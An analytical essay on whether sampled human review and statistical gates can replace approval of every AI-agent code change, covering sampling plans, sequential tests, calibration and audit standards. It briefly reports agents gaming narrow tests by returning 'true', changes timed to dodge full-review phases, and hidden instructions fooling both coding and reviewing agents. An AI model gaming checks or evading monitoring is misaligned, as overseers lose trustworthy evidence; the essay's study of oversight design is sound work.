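Rewind keeps adjusting its reviewer, Diff Vader, after launch. Engineers react to its comments with a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a puzzled face. Each week, a manager or technical lead spends about half an hour on a summary of the reactions and decides whether to keep a pattern of comment, suppress it or retire the prompt behind it. Each decision becomes a PR that a person reviews, and Diff Vader never edits its own prompts.

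This process is good at removing false alarms, but it doesn't catch defects the AI reviewer misses, because engineers can vote only on existing comments. The weekly decisions therefore tend to make the AI reviewer comment less, which relaxes the gate without evidence that relaxing it is safe. Rewind limits this by letting each suppression expire after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. Its formal quarterly review samples the AI reviewer's comments. Also sampling approvals without comments would help it find missed defects.

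### PagerDuty's rate of approval without changes

PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes a system for deciding which changes by the company's AI agents could merge without a person reading them. PagerDuty, which makes software for handling outages, sorts the changes into fifty groups based on ten kinds of work and five levels of impact. For each group, it tracks the share of agents' PRs that a person approved without asking for revisions (the "changeless approval rate"). A group would qualify for automatic approval once PagerDuty had seen enough examples and the rate was above the group's threshold. As of July 2026, the system was only collecting data and made no merge decisions.

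PagerDuty acknowledges that this rate can't distinguish an excellent PR from one that nobody read carefully, so a threshold could favour groups with less careful reviewers. Suppose agents make equally good changes in two groups, but careful reviewers ask for revisions to 10% of PRs in the first and hurried reviewers ask for revisions to 1% in the second. At a threshold of 95%, only the second group would qualify for automatic approval, although the company knows less about the quality of its changes.

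Dividing reviews among fifty groups also slows the collection of evidence. If people review 300 sampled changes a month, split equally, each group gets six, and 299 clean reviews of one group would take more than four years. Testing many groups separately also makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. If all fifty had escape rates exactly at the limit, two or three would still pass a test at 95% confidence. PagerDuty allows one rule to cover several groups, which helps if the groups are similar.

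Once a group starts merging automatically, it stops receiving the human approvals that justified doing so. PagerDuty plans to have people review a sample of the merged changes and to watch reverts, follow-up fixes and incidents. It also suggests returning a group to full human review from time to time, partly because engineers who adopt agents early may be more forgiving of the agents' mistakes. Engineering leaders would decide when to withdraw permission, rather than leaving it to an automatic rule. They could then allow for circumstances such as a major launch, but PagerDuty would lose the protection of limits fixed in advance, such as Vercel's.

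### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943, Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for switching between full inspection and sampling. A company that applied it to auto-approved changes would follow three steps:

1. Review every change that passes the gate until i changes in a row are sound.
2. Then review only a randomly chosen fraction f of them.
3. When a reviewer finds a defect, return to reviewing every change.

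The gate's threshold stays the same throughout. Full review suspends its power to approve changes alone, and a run of sound changes restores it.

Let p be the share of changes that pass the gate with a defect. The plan alternates between a period of full review, which lasts u changes on average, and a period of sampling, which lasts v changes on average:

u = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i)

v = 1 / (fp)

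Reviewers read all u changes in the first period and about fv in the second, so the share of changes they read is (u + fv) / (u + v). This simplifies to:

share reviewed = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

Take i = 100 and f = 5%. When 1% of changes are defective, full review lasts 173 changes on average, followed by 2,000 changes of sampling. When 5% are defective, a run of 100 sound changes is so rare that full review lasts about 3,360 changes, and sampling then lasts only 400. If engineers fix every defect that reviewers find, the results are:

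| Defect rate among changes that pass the gate | Share reviewed | Defect rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% |

The last column never rises above about 1.5%. When the gate gets much worse, people read so many changes that they remove most of the defects. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit, and a company can set it to the level it wants by choosing i and f.

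Reviewers detect a sudden problem more slowly than the table suggests. If they review 5% of changes, an average of 19 defective changes merge before they draw one. At the 3% rate in the running example, the average is 32, and if reviewers recognise only half the defects they read, it rises to about 66. A new kind of mistake that affects ten changes a month would then go unnoticed for more than six months on average, and faulty changes would reach users long before engineers could start repairing the gate.

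Dodge's limit assumes, among other things, statistical control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines this as every item having the same chance of a defect, independent of the others. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but the limit is different. In the worst case, every change is sound during full review and defective during sampling. On average, each cycle then has 100 sound changes followed by 20 defective ones, and reviewers catch one of the 20, so 19 of every 120 changes (16%) merge with a defect.

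Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this worst case unrealistic because it requires an "evil demon" who always knows what the inspector is doing. In software, though, authors could save awkward changes until full review ends, or the company could switch to a worse model soon after the old one passed. Keeping the current phase secret from authors and agents prevents the first problem, and returning to full review after each model update reduces the second.

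Dodge also assumed that inspectors never miss a defect. Suppose 5% of changes are defective and reviewers recognise half of the defective changes they read. They now find defects half as often, so the plan returns to full review less often, and they read 40% of changes instead of 90%. About 4% of merged changes would then be defective, well above the promised limit of 1.5%. Rodriguez and Jeske (2018), in *Short-Run Contexts and Imperfect Testing for Continuous Sampling Plans*, built a simulation that allows for such misses, and a company could use a similar one to choose i and f based on its reviewers' measured detection rate.

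Using the same reviews to estimate the defect rate can bias the estimate, because each finding affects how many changes people read next. Under a simpler rule, where reviewers stop at the first defect, dividing one by the number of changes read gives an estimate that averages 4.7% when the true rate is 1%, because an early defect produces a very high figure. Australia's biosecurity inspectors use Dodge's plan on low-risk imports, and Decrouez and Robinson derive corrections for its milder bias in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*. A company can avoid the bias by fixing the period in advance and weighting each defect by the inverse of the chance that its change would be reviewed.

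Few companies could return to reading all 10,000 changes a month, since that would take about 1,670 hours. The plan is more practical for a single runbook or type of task, where one defect sends perhaps 200 changes a month back to people. Later versions react less abruptly. In one, reviewers continue sampling after a defect and return to full review only if they find another within a set number of sampled changes. A US military standard also caps the length of full review, after which inspectors stop and the producer has to correct the process. A software company that reaches the cap should switch the gate off and repair it.

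### Rules based on batches

The international standard ISO 2859-1 sets rules for switching between levels of inspection for goods that arrive in batches. Their stated purposes in the latest edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), are to protect the buyer automatically when quality falls and to reward consistently good quality with less inspection.

Inspection starts at a normal level. FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, written for food inspectors, quotes the rules for tightening it from the 1999 edition of ISO 2859-1. Inspectors switch to tightened inspection as soon as two of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, and return to normal after five consecutive batches pass. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* also covers reduced inspection, which a producer earns when a score based on its recent results reaches 30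 and loses when a batch fails. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, inspection stops.

To apply these rules, a company could treat each week's auto-approved changes as a batch. Suppose people review 75 changes a week, and a week fails if they find three or more defects. At an escape rate of 1%, a week has a 4% chance of failing, and the chance that at least two weeks in five fail is 1.4%. At an escape rate of 4%, those chances are 58% and 90%. A single defect never triggers a switch, which avoids much of the disruption that Dodge's plan can cause, but the company may take several weeks to react.

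ISO intends the rules for a series of batches from one producer using one process, and tells inspectors to treat different producers or processes separately. Two coding agents with different models count as different processes. If a company combines their changes in one batch, the better agent's sound ones can hide the other's defects. The 2026 edition also has a section on inspection errors, which a company with imperfect reviewers would need.

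### Checking the results after every review

If a company tests for a higher escape rate every month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve independent tests is 46%. Testing after every review raises that chance further unless the method accounts for repeated testing.

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. To use it, the company chooses an acceptable escape rate and an unacceptable one, say 1% and 3%. After each review, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at 3% than at 1%. A defect multiplies this ratio by 3, and a sound change multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. The company tightens the gate if the ratio reaches 19 and keeps the current setting if it falls to 1/19. These boundaries keep the chance of tightening the gate at a 1% escape rate,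 or of leaving it alone at 3%, to about 5% each, however often the company checks the results.

With these settings, 145 clean reviews are enough to accept the gate, and three defects within the first 20 reviews are enough to tighten it. Each defect adds about 54 to the number of clean reviews needed for acceptance. The test takes about 290 reviews on average if the true rate is 1% and about 200 if it is 3%. A fixed-size test would need roughly 500. Accepting the gate means only that 1% fits the results much better than 3%, not that the rate is below 1%.

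Wald's test ends with a decision, but a company has to monitor a gate for as long as it is in use. For continuous monitoring, Hryniewicz recommends a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In this example, the company would add 54 points for each defect, subtract one for each sound change, and raise an alarm when the total reached a set level. The total would never fall below zero, so a long clean record couldn't build up credit that would delay the alarm when the gate got worse.

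A confidence sequence is more flexible because it doesn't require the company to choose two rates. It gives a range for the escape rate after every review. If the true rate stays constant, there is a 95% chance that all the ranges contain it. The company can tighten the gate when the whole range is above its limit and relax it when the whole range is below. However, the ranges are wider. One simple version, which starts by treating every escape rate as equally likely, gives an upper bound of 2.9% after 300 clean reviews, compared with 1% from the rule of three. Versions designed for low rates give narrower ranges.

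| Method | When to tighten | When to relax | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge's plan | One defect in the sample | A run of sound changes | May require people to read everything |
| ISO 2859-1 | Two of five batches fail | Five batches pass, or a high score | Slow to react |
| Wald's test | Results fit the unacceptable rate much better | Results fit the acceptable rate much better | Ends with one decision |
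| Confidence sequence | Whole range is above the limit | Whole range is below the limit | Needs more reviews |

In this table, relaxing under Dodge's plan and the ISO rules means that people read fewer of the changes that the gate already approves. Wald's test and confidence sequences can also support a looser threshold for the gate, but only if the reviews cover the changes that the looser threshold would admit.

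### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Two recent statistical methods set the threshold directly, using a calibration set. Here, that would be a random sample of changes that people have judged and the gate has scored for risk. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses these methods to decide when a language model can stop reasoning and answer.

Learn-then-Test treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and accepts only thresholds for which the data reject it. Suppose a company wants an escape rate below 2%, and reviewers have read 1,200 changes from the safest 40% of all incoming changes:

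| Threshold | Changes read | Defects found | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 10% | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Safest 20% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Safest 30% | 900 | 8 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Safest 40% | 1,200 | 17 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

The company starts with the strictest threshold and moves down the table until an upper bound exceeds 2%, so it chooses the safest 30%. The observed rate at 40% is also below 2%, but there is too little evidence to rule out a true rate above 2%. Because the order is fixed in advance and the company stops at the first failure, the chance of choosing a threshold whose true rate exceeds 2% is at most 5%.

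Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee because it keeps only the expected loss below the limit. The loss might be one for each defective change the gate approves and zero for every other change. The expected loss is an average over many possible calibration sets, so a company with an unlucky set could still choose a threshold that puts its loss above the limit.

Both guarantees assume that the calibration changes are exchangeable with the ones the gate will judge later, meaning that their order carries no information about them. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) states this condition for conformal risk control. The condition fails if the company adopts a new coding model, starts a different kind of project or lets agents learn which changes the gate approves. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested thresholds for controlling how language models use other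 software. As the data shifted, errors under a fixed threshold rose above the permitted level, while recalibration kept them under control. The paper recommends measuring how far the data have shifted and recalibrating before errors under the fixed threshold are likely to exceed the limit.

The guarantee also covers only defects that reviewers recognised. If they catch half, the true escape rate in the example could be close to twice the 2% limit. Recalibrating with more changes doesn't correct this, so the company has to allow for its reviewers' detection rate when it sets the limit. To keep the true rate below 2%, it would have to aim for 1%, which only the safest 10% of changes in the table would meet.

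## Whether a sample can replace approval of every change

A company that calibrates its gates well may be able to use a sample to show that fewer than 1% of the changes they approve contain a blocking defect. This is evidence that the gates' decisions are usually correct, but it cannot show that a particular change is sound if nobody read it.

### A payment change that merged unread

The online shop's gates automatically approved 120,000 changes last year. Reviewers read 3,600 of them, and the escape rate, corrected for reviewers' mistakes, was only 0.5%. An agent then edits a shared networking function so that it resends a request if it gets no reply within two seconds. The change is four lines long, the file is outside the payments folder and the tests pass, so the gates approve it. But the checkout page uses the same function to charge cards. Ten days later the payment provider slows down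 for an evening, the function repeats charges that had already gone through, and 2,000 customers pay twice.

The 0.5% estimate may still be right. It implies about 50 defective changes in every 10,000, and this was one of them. But if the finance director asks why the shop trusted this change, the engineers can only answer that it passed the gates, and that changes which do are usually free of defects.

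Human approval would have given less certainty than the director might imagine. If a change has a 0.5% chance of being defective and reviewers catch half of all defects, approval lowers that chance to about 0.25%. But approval would still have been evidence about these four lines. A reviewer who knew that the checkout page used the function might have asked what happens when the provider receives the same charge twice.

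### Reading everything, before or after the merge

The best argument for having a person approve every change is that the person judges the change itself before it can do any harm. People also find things that machines miss. Sigma Prime, a security audit firm, reports that language models still miss roughly 20% of critical bugs, and that finding them takes manual review, which makes up about 60% of an audit. The firm sells manual review, but some of its clients have good reason to pay for it because their code is very hard to change after release.

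Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives another reason to keep a human reader. Programmers who wrote code by hand got nowhere unless they first understood the system. An agent can produce a change that passes every test without anyone having understood it, so a reviewer may be the first person who tries. By the same argument, AI-written code is harder to review well.

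A company can review every change after the merge instead of before it, as Mirage Security does in its weekly review of all auto-approved changes. Nobody waits for approval, and reading every change eliminates sampling error. If reviewers recognise half of all defects, they have a 50% chance of catching the networking change before the slow evening, compared with 1.5% if they read a 3% sample just as promptly.

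This policy saves waiting time but no reading time. Reading 100 changes a week at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours, which a small company can manage. The running example's 10,000 changes a month would take 1,667 hours, the work of about ten full-time reviewers. With a weekly review, a change also runs for three or four days on average before anyone reads it.

### Checking code that nobody reads

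The programmer Peter Lavigne argues that code always needs verifying but doesn't always need reading. In a passage quoted in Conffab's *Toward automated verification of unreviewed AI-generated code* (2026), he defines review as reading code line by line, and verification as confirming that the code is correct through review, machine-enforceable constraints, or both.

Lavigne tried this on FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program counts upwards but replaces multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". According to a summary published under the same title, the experiment combined two techniques. Property-based testing runs the code on many random inputs and checks that a stated rule holds for all of them, for instance that every multiple of 15 gives "FizzBuzz". Mutation testing makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a 3 with a 4, and checks that the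 tests then fail, because tests that still pass are too weak to rely on.

The online shop could specify that no order ever leads to more than one charge, however slowly the payment provider replies. A gate that tested this property on every change, using a simulated provider, could have stopped the networking change before it merged. A sample cannot give that assurance for the changes it leaves out. But the gate covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify, and before the incident the shop's engineers hadn't thought of this one. Reading a sample is one way to find missing properties.

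Commenters on Hacker News objected that FizzBuzz is self-contained and has almost no complexity. One wrote that the harder questions in a real codebase are whether the code is fast enough and whether the team can build on it later. Another objection was that Lavigne's code could not have side effects, meaning it could not change anything outside itself. Charging a card is a side effect, so the experiment leaves out the kind of code that matters most here. *Verify AI Code Without Reading It* (2026) also quotes Lavigne conceding that setting up the constraints currently takes more work than reading the code.

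StrongDM, which makes security software, has taken the idea much further. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the company's agents at first passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true". The team replaced tests with scenarios, which describe from start to finish how a customer would use the product, and often stored them outside the codebase so that agents couldn't rewrite them. It also built working replicas of services such as Slack and Google Drive, where it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user.

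A replica of a payment provider that sometimes replied late could have exposed the double charges. But McCarthy publishes no figures on defects or incidents, so it's impossible to compare StrongDM's results with those of companies that read code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that the same technology writes the software and judges it. Having a person test someone else's code is useful largely because the two people bring different assumptions and make different mistakes. If one model does both jobs, it may overlook the possibility of a late reply both when writing the code and when judging it.

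### How good the old review was

In the running example, 95 of the month's 10,000 auto-approved changes contain a blocking defect. The table assumes that a careful reader takes ten minutes per change and recognises half the defects, while a hurried reader takes one minute and recognises a tenth.

| Policy | Reading time per month | Defects readers find | When they find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approval of every change | 1,667 hours | About 48 | Before the merge |
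| Hurried approval of every change | 167 hours | About 10 | Before the merge |
| Careful reading of every change afterwards | 1,667 hours | About 48 | Within about a week |
| Careful reading of 300 sampled changes | 50 hours | 1 or 2 | Usually after the merge |
| No reading | None | None | – |

A sample is far worse than even hurried approval at catching defects directly. It can compete only if its findings are used to improve the gates. A new rule that stopped 30 mistakes about dates each month would prevent three times as many defects as hurried approval does, and a second rule that stopped as many would bring the total above what careful approval prevents. But the findings may not yield rules that broad.

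The right choice therefore depends on how thorough a company's mandatory review was. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, cites 2008 research in which Capers Jones found that formal inspections caught 60–65% of latent defects, compared with about 30% for most forms of testing. Few companies still hold such inspections. Reviewers at Vercel had approved more than half of PRs without a comment, which may put them closer to the table's second row than its first. Before a company abolishes mandatory review, it can plant defects in ordinary PRs to measure how many its reviewers catch.

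### Whether a mistake can be undone

The shop can refund customers who paid twice, although some will have paid overdraft fees in the meantime and some won't come back. A data leak is worse because no refund or revert can make the data private again. North gives a less obvious example from Rewind, a backup company. A change to its retention policy, which sets how long it keeps customers' data, is irreversible in a way that a new feature is not, because reverting the change doesn't bring back the backups it deleted.

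A sample can reasonably replace approval where mistakes are easy to undo and somebody will notice them. It's a poor replacement where one mistake does permanent damage, because reviewers will usually read the change too late or not at all. Reading every change a week later would also be too late. Changes that could do such damage need a careful reader before the merge, a gate that checks for the specific danger, or preferably both. They are hard to recognise, though, since no gate flagged the networking change.

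### Who answers for an unread change

The shop owes its customers their money back whether or not anyone read the code. It is less clear who inside the company should answer for the mistake, and for a company that sells software to others, the legal position may be unclear too. Stanford Law School argues that the law assumes somebody looked at the work. If an access-control product fails because of an error that nobody saw, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider or the company that sold the product. The contracts still contain the same disclaimers as when people wrote and reviewed every line.

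Customers also have no good way to judge a vendor's answer when they ask how it built the software. Stanford Law School notes that no standard defines an adequate satisfaction score. A random sample would help by providing an escape rate with an upper bound, measured by people whose detection rate the company has tested. Outsiders can question and compare that figure.

Bakker (2026) argues in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews* that the developer who opens a PR should be responsible for it, however much of it an agent wrote. That developer needn't know every line but must understand the risks and any changes in behaviour. Bakker thinks developers should use review to get advice on specific decisions, such as a changed default setting, rather than to check whether colleagues did their jobs. They should merge other changes without review if the team has enough trust and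 good enough checks. This rule is sensible for a developer who directs one agent closely, but it is less useful when an agent opens hundreds of PRs from a standing instruction, because nobody can understand each one.

Many engineers want a person to remain responsible. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) describes research in which developers wanted AI to flag risky changes and take over routine checks, but not to merge code by itself or take final accountability. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* summarises work by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects; 74% of those policies required human involvement.

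### What auditors require

Many software companies need to satisfy auditors before large customers will buy from them. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Companies can also seek certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security.

The SOC 2 criterion for changes, CC8.1, requires an organisation to authorise, document, test, approve and implement changes in a way that meets its objectives, as quoted in KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Academy*. It doesn't mention a person reading code. Each criterion comes with more detailed "points of focus". One for CC8.1, given in Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes*, calls for a process that approves changes "prior to implementation". According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria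 for SOC 2 Reports*, a 2022 revision added separation of duties, so that nobody can approve or test their own work.

AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) says that applying the criteria takes judgment, that managers may adapt these points of focus to their circumstances, and that an assessment need not address every one. Controls must provide "reasonable assurance", which is assurance about a process. In the more demanding type of SOC 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout a period. Auditors commonly do this by taking a sample of the period's changes and checking that each was approved.

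Auditors already sample changes to check that an approval control works, but every change is still supposed to go through that control. Reviewing a change after it goes live can't count as approving it before implementation. A company that lets gates approve changes would have to present the gate's decision as the approval, and the human sample as evidence that the gate works. It seems unsettled whether auditors accept this. In Vanta Community's *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a company considering AI-only approval for some tiers asks whether anyone's auditor has accepted it.

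ISO 27001 is firmer about separation of duties. Conflicting duties "shall be segregated", according to Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls*. In the accompanying guidance, ISO/IEC 27002 (identical Indian edition published by the Bureau of Indian Standards as *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection*, 2022), examples of duties that may need separating include writing and reviewing code, and starting, approving and carrying out a change. Under this guidance, no single person should be able to change both development and live systems without prior review and approval. Small organisations that can't separate duties should consider other controls, such as monitoring, audit trails and supervision by managers.

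Parts of this guidance suit a tiered system. Under the guidance, testing should be in proportion to the importance of the system and the potential impact of the change. People may delegate security tasks, but they remain accountable and should check that others have done the tasks correctly. An engineering manager who delegates approval to a gate could use a random sample for that check.

The standards don't settle whether an AI reviewer counts as a separate party. GitHub's *Generative AI-enabled compliance for software development* (2023) said the separate reviewer of code could be "human or AI-powered", though GitHub sells AI tools. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, from an audit firm, calls for at least two individuals to take part in every code change. Peer review is one of the four ways it lists to do this. Another is to have someone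 approve each release before it goes live, and one such approval could cover many changes.

Separation of duties is meant to prevent fraud and error. Two accounts that run the same model offer weak protection, because a hidden instruction that tricks the agent writing the code may also trick the agent reviewing it.

### Rewind's merge rule

Rewind lets its AI reviewer approve a PR written by an agent, but only a person can merge it, and that person becomes the accountable engineer. North says this is how Rewind keeps duties separate, and reports that the company involved its head of compliance from the start. Rewind also listed thirteen ways the system could fail, including a malicious PR and a model update that worsens the reviewer's judgment, and rated the remaining risk of each as low or minimal. Kosli, which sells compliance tools to software teams, has tried a pipeline in which agents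 do everything from picking up a task to preparing the merge, and a person makes only the final decision.

The rule stops an agent from releasing code by itself and guarantees that a named person had the chance to refuse, but not that the person read anything. At five seconds per click, one engineer could merge the example month's 10,000 changes in 14 hours. If the company expected the engineer to read each change, the work would again take 1,667 hours.

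A strict auditor might also notice that some changes involve only one person. When Rewind's AI approves a PR that an engineer wrote, that same engineer can merge it. An agent's PR also involves only one person if the engineer who assigned the task merges the result. Rewind's thorough records may still satisfy an auditor, since each approval comes with its reasons, test results and the name of whoever merged the PR. After a failure, these records make it easier to find out what happened, but they don't give anyone an understanding of the code beforehand.

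### What review does besides finding defects

Houck, who writes for the developer-productivity company DX, argues that besides catching defects, review spreads knowledge of the system, gives a team a sense of shared ownership and teaches junior engineers how experienced ones think. Houck notes that Meta's RADAR team also warns that knowledge transfer could suffer as automated review expands, and recommends that companies monitor it.

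A random sample replaces little of this. If a part of the codebase receives 20 auto-approved changes in a month and people read 3% of all changes, there is a 54% chance that nobody reads any of the 20 (0.97^20). After a year or two, the code may differ greatly from what the team remembers. According to Stanford Law School, the greatest danger of software that nobody reads is that when it fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it. That may be too pessimistic, since engineers can ask an agent to explain unfamiliar code, but they would then depend on the explanation being right.

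Junior engineers also lose feedback from senior colleagues, because their first PRs are often small, safe fixes, which gates are most likely to approve. A company could keep human review of each engineer's PRs during their first year and have juniors read sampled changes alongside an experienced reviewer. It should record the junior's verdict separately, so that training doesn't distort the estimate of the escape rate.

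Review may also improve work before anyone reads it, because authors who expect a reader take more care. At a 3% sampling fraction, an author with 20 auto-approved changes a month has a 46% chance of having at least one read, and an 84% chance over three months. That may be enough to keep people careful if reviewers share their findings. But the effect is easy to exaggerate. In a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers that Houck cites, only 26% always wrote a detailed description of the code they sent for review. Expecting a reader makes an agent more careful only to the extent that its training or instructions produce that behavior.

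### More time for riskier changes

Supporters reply that reviewing every change spreads attention too thinly. North observes that at Rewind, a corrected typo and a change to the barrier between customers' data used to compete for the same senior engineers' time. If gates approve 9,000 low-risk changes that would each have taken ten minutes to read, reviewers save 1,500 hours. Spending a tenth of that on 1,000 riskier changes would add nine minutes to each review, almost doubling its length.

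The best evidence that reviewers do better with fewer PRs to read comes from Vercel, where review of high-risk PRs became faster and more critical after the rollout. This evidence only compares one company before and after, and the classifier might also have drawn reviewers' attention to security by labelling those PRs. But the result is what one would expect from a lighter review load.

The time saved by auto-approval may not go to review. Houck reports earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend only about 7% of their time reviewing code, and managers may want them to produce more. A company that justifies auto-approval by promising closer review of risky changes should therefore set aside hours for that review and check, for instance by planting defects, that reviewers catch more in the risky changes than they did before.
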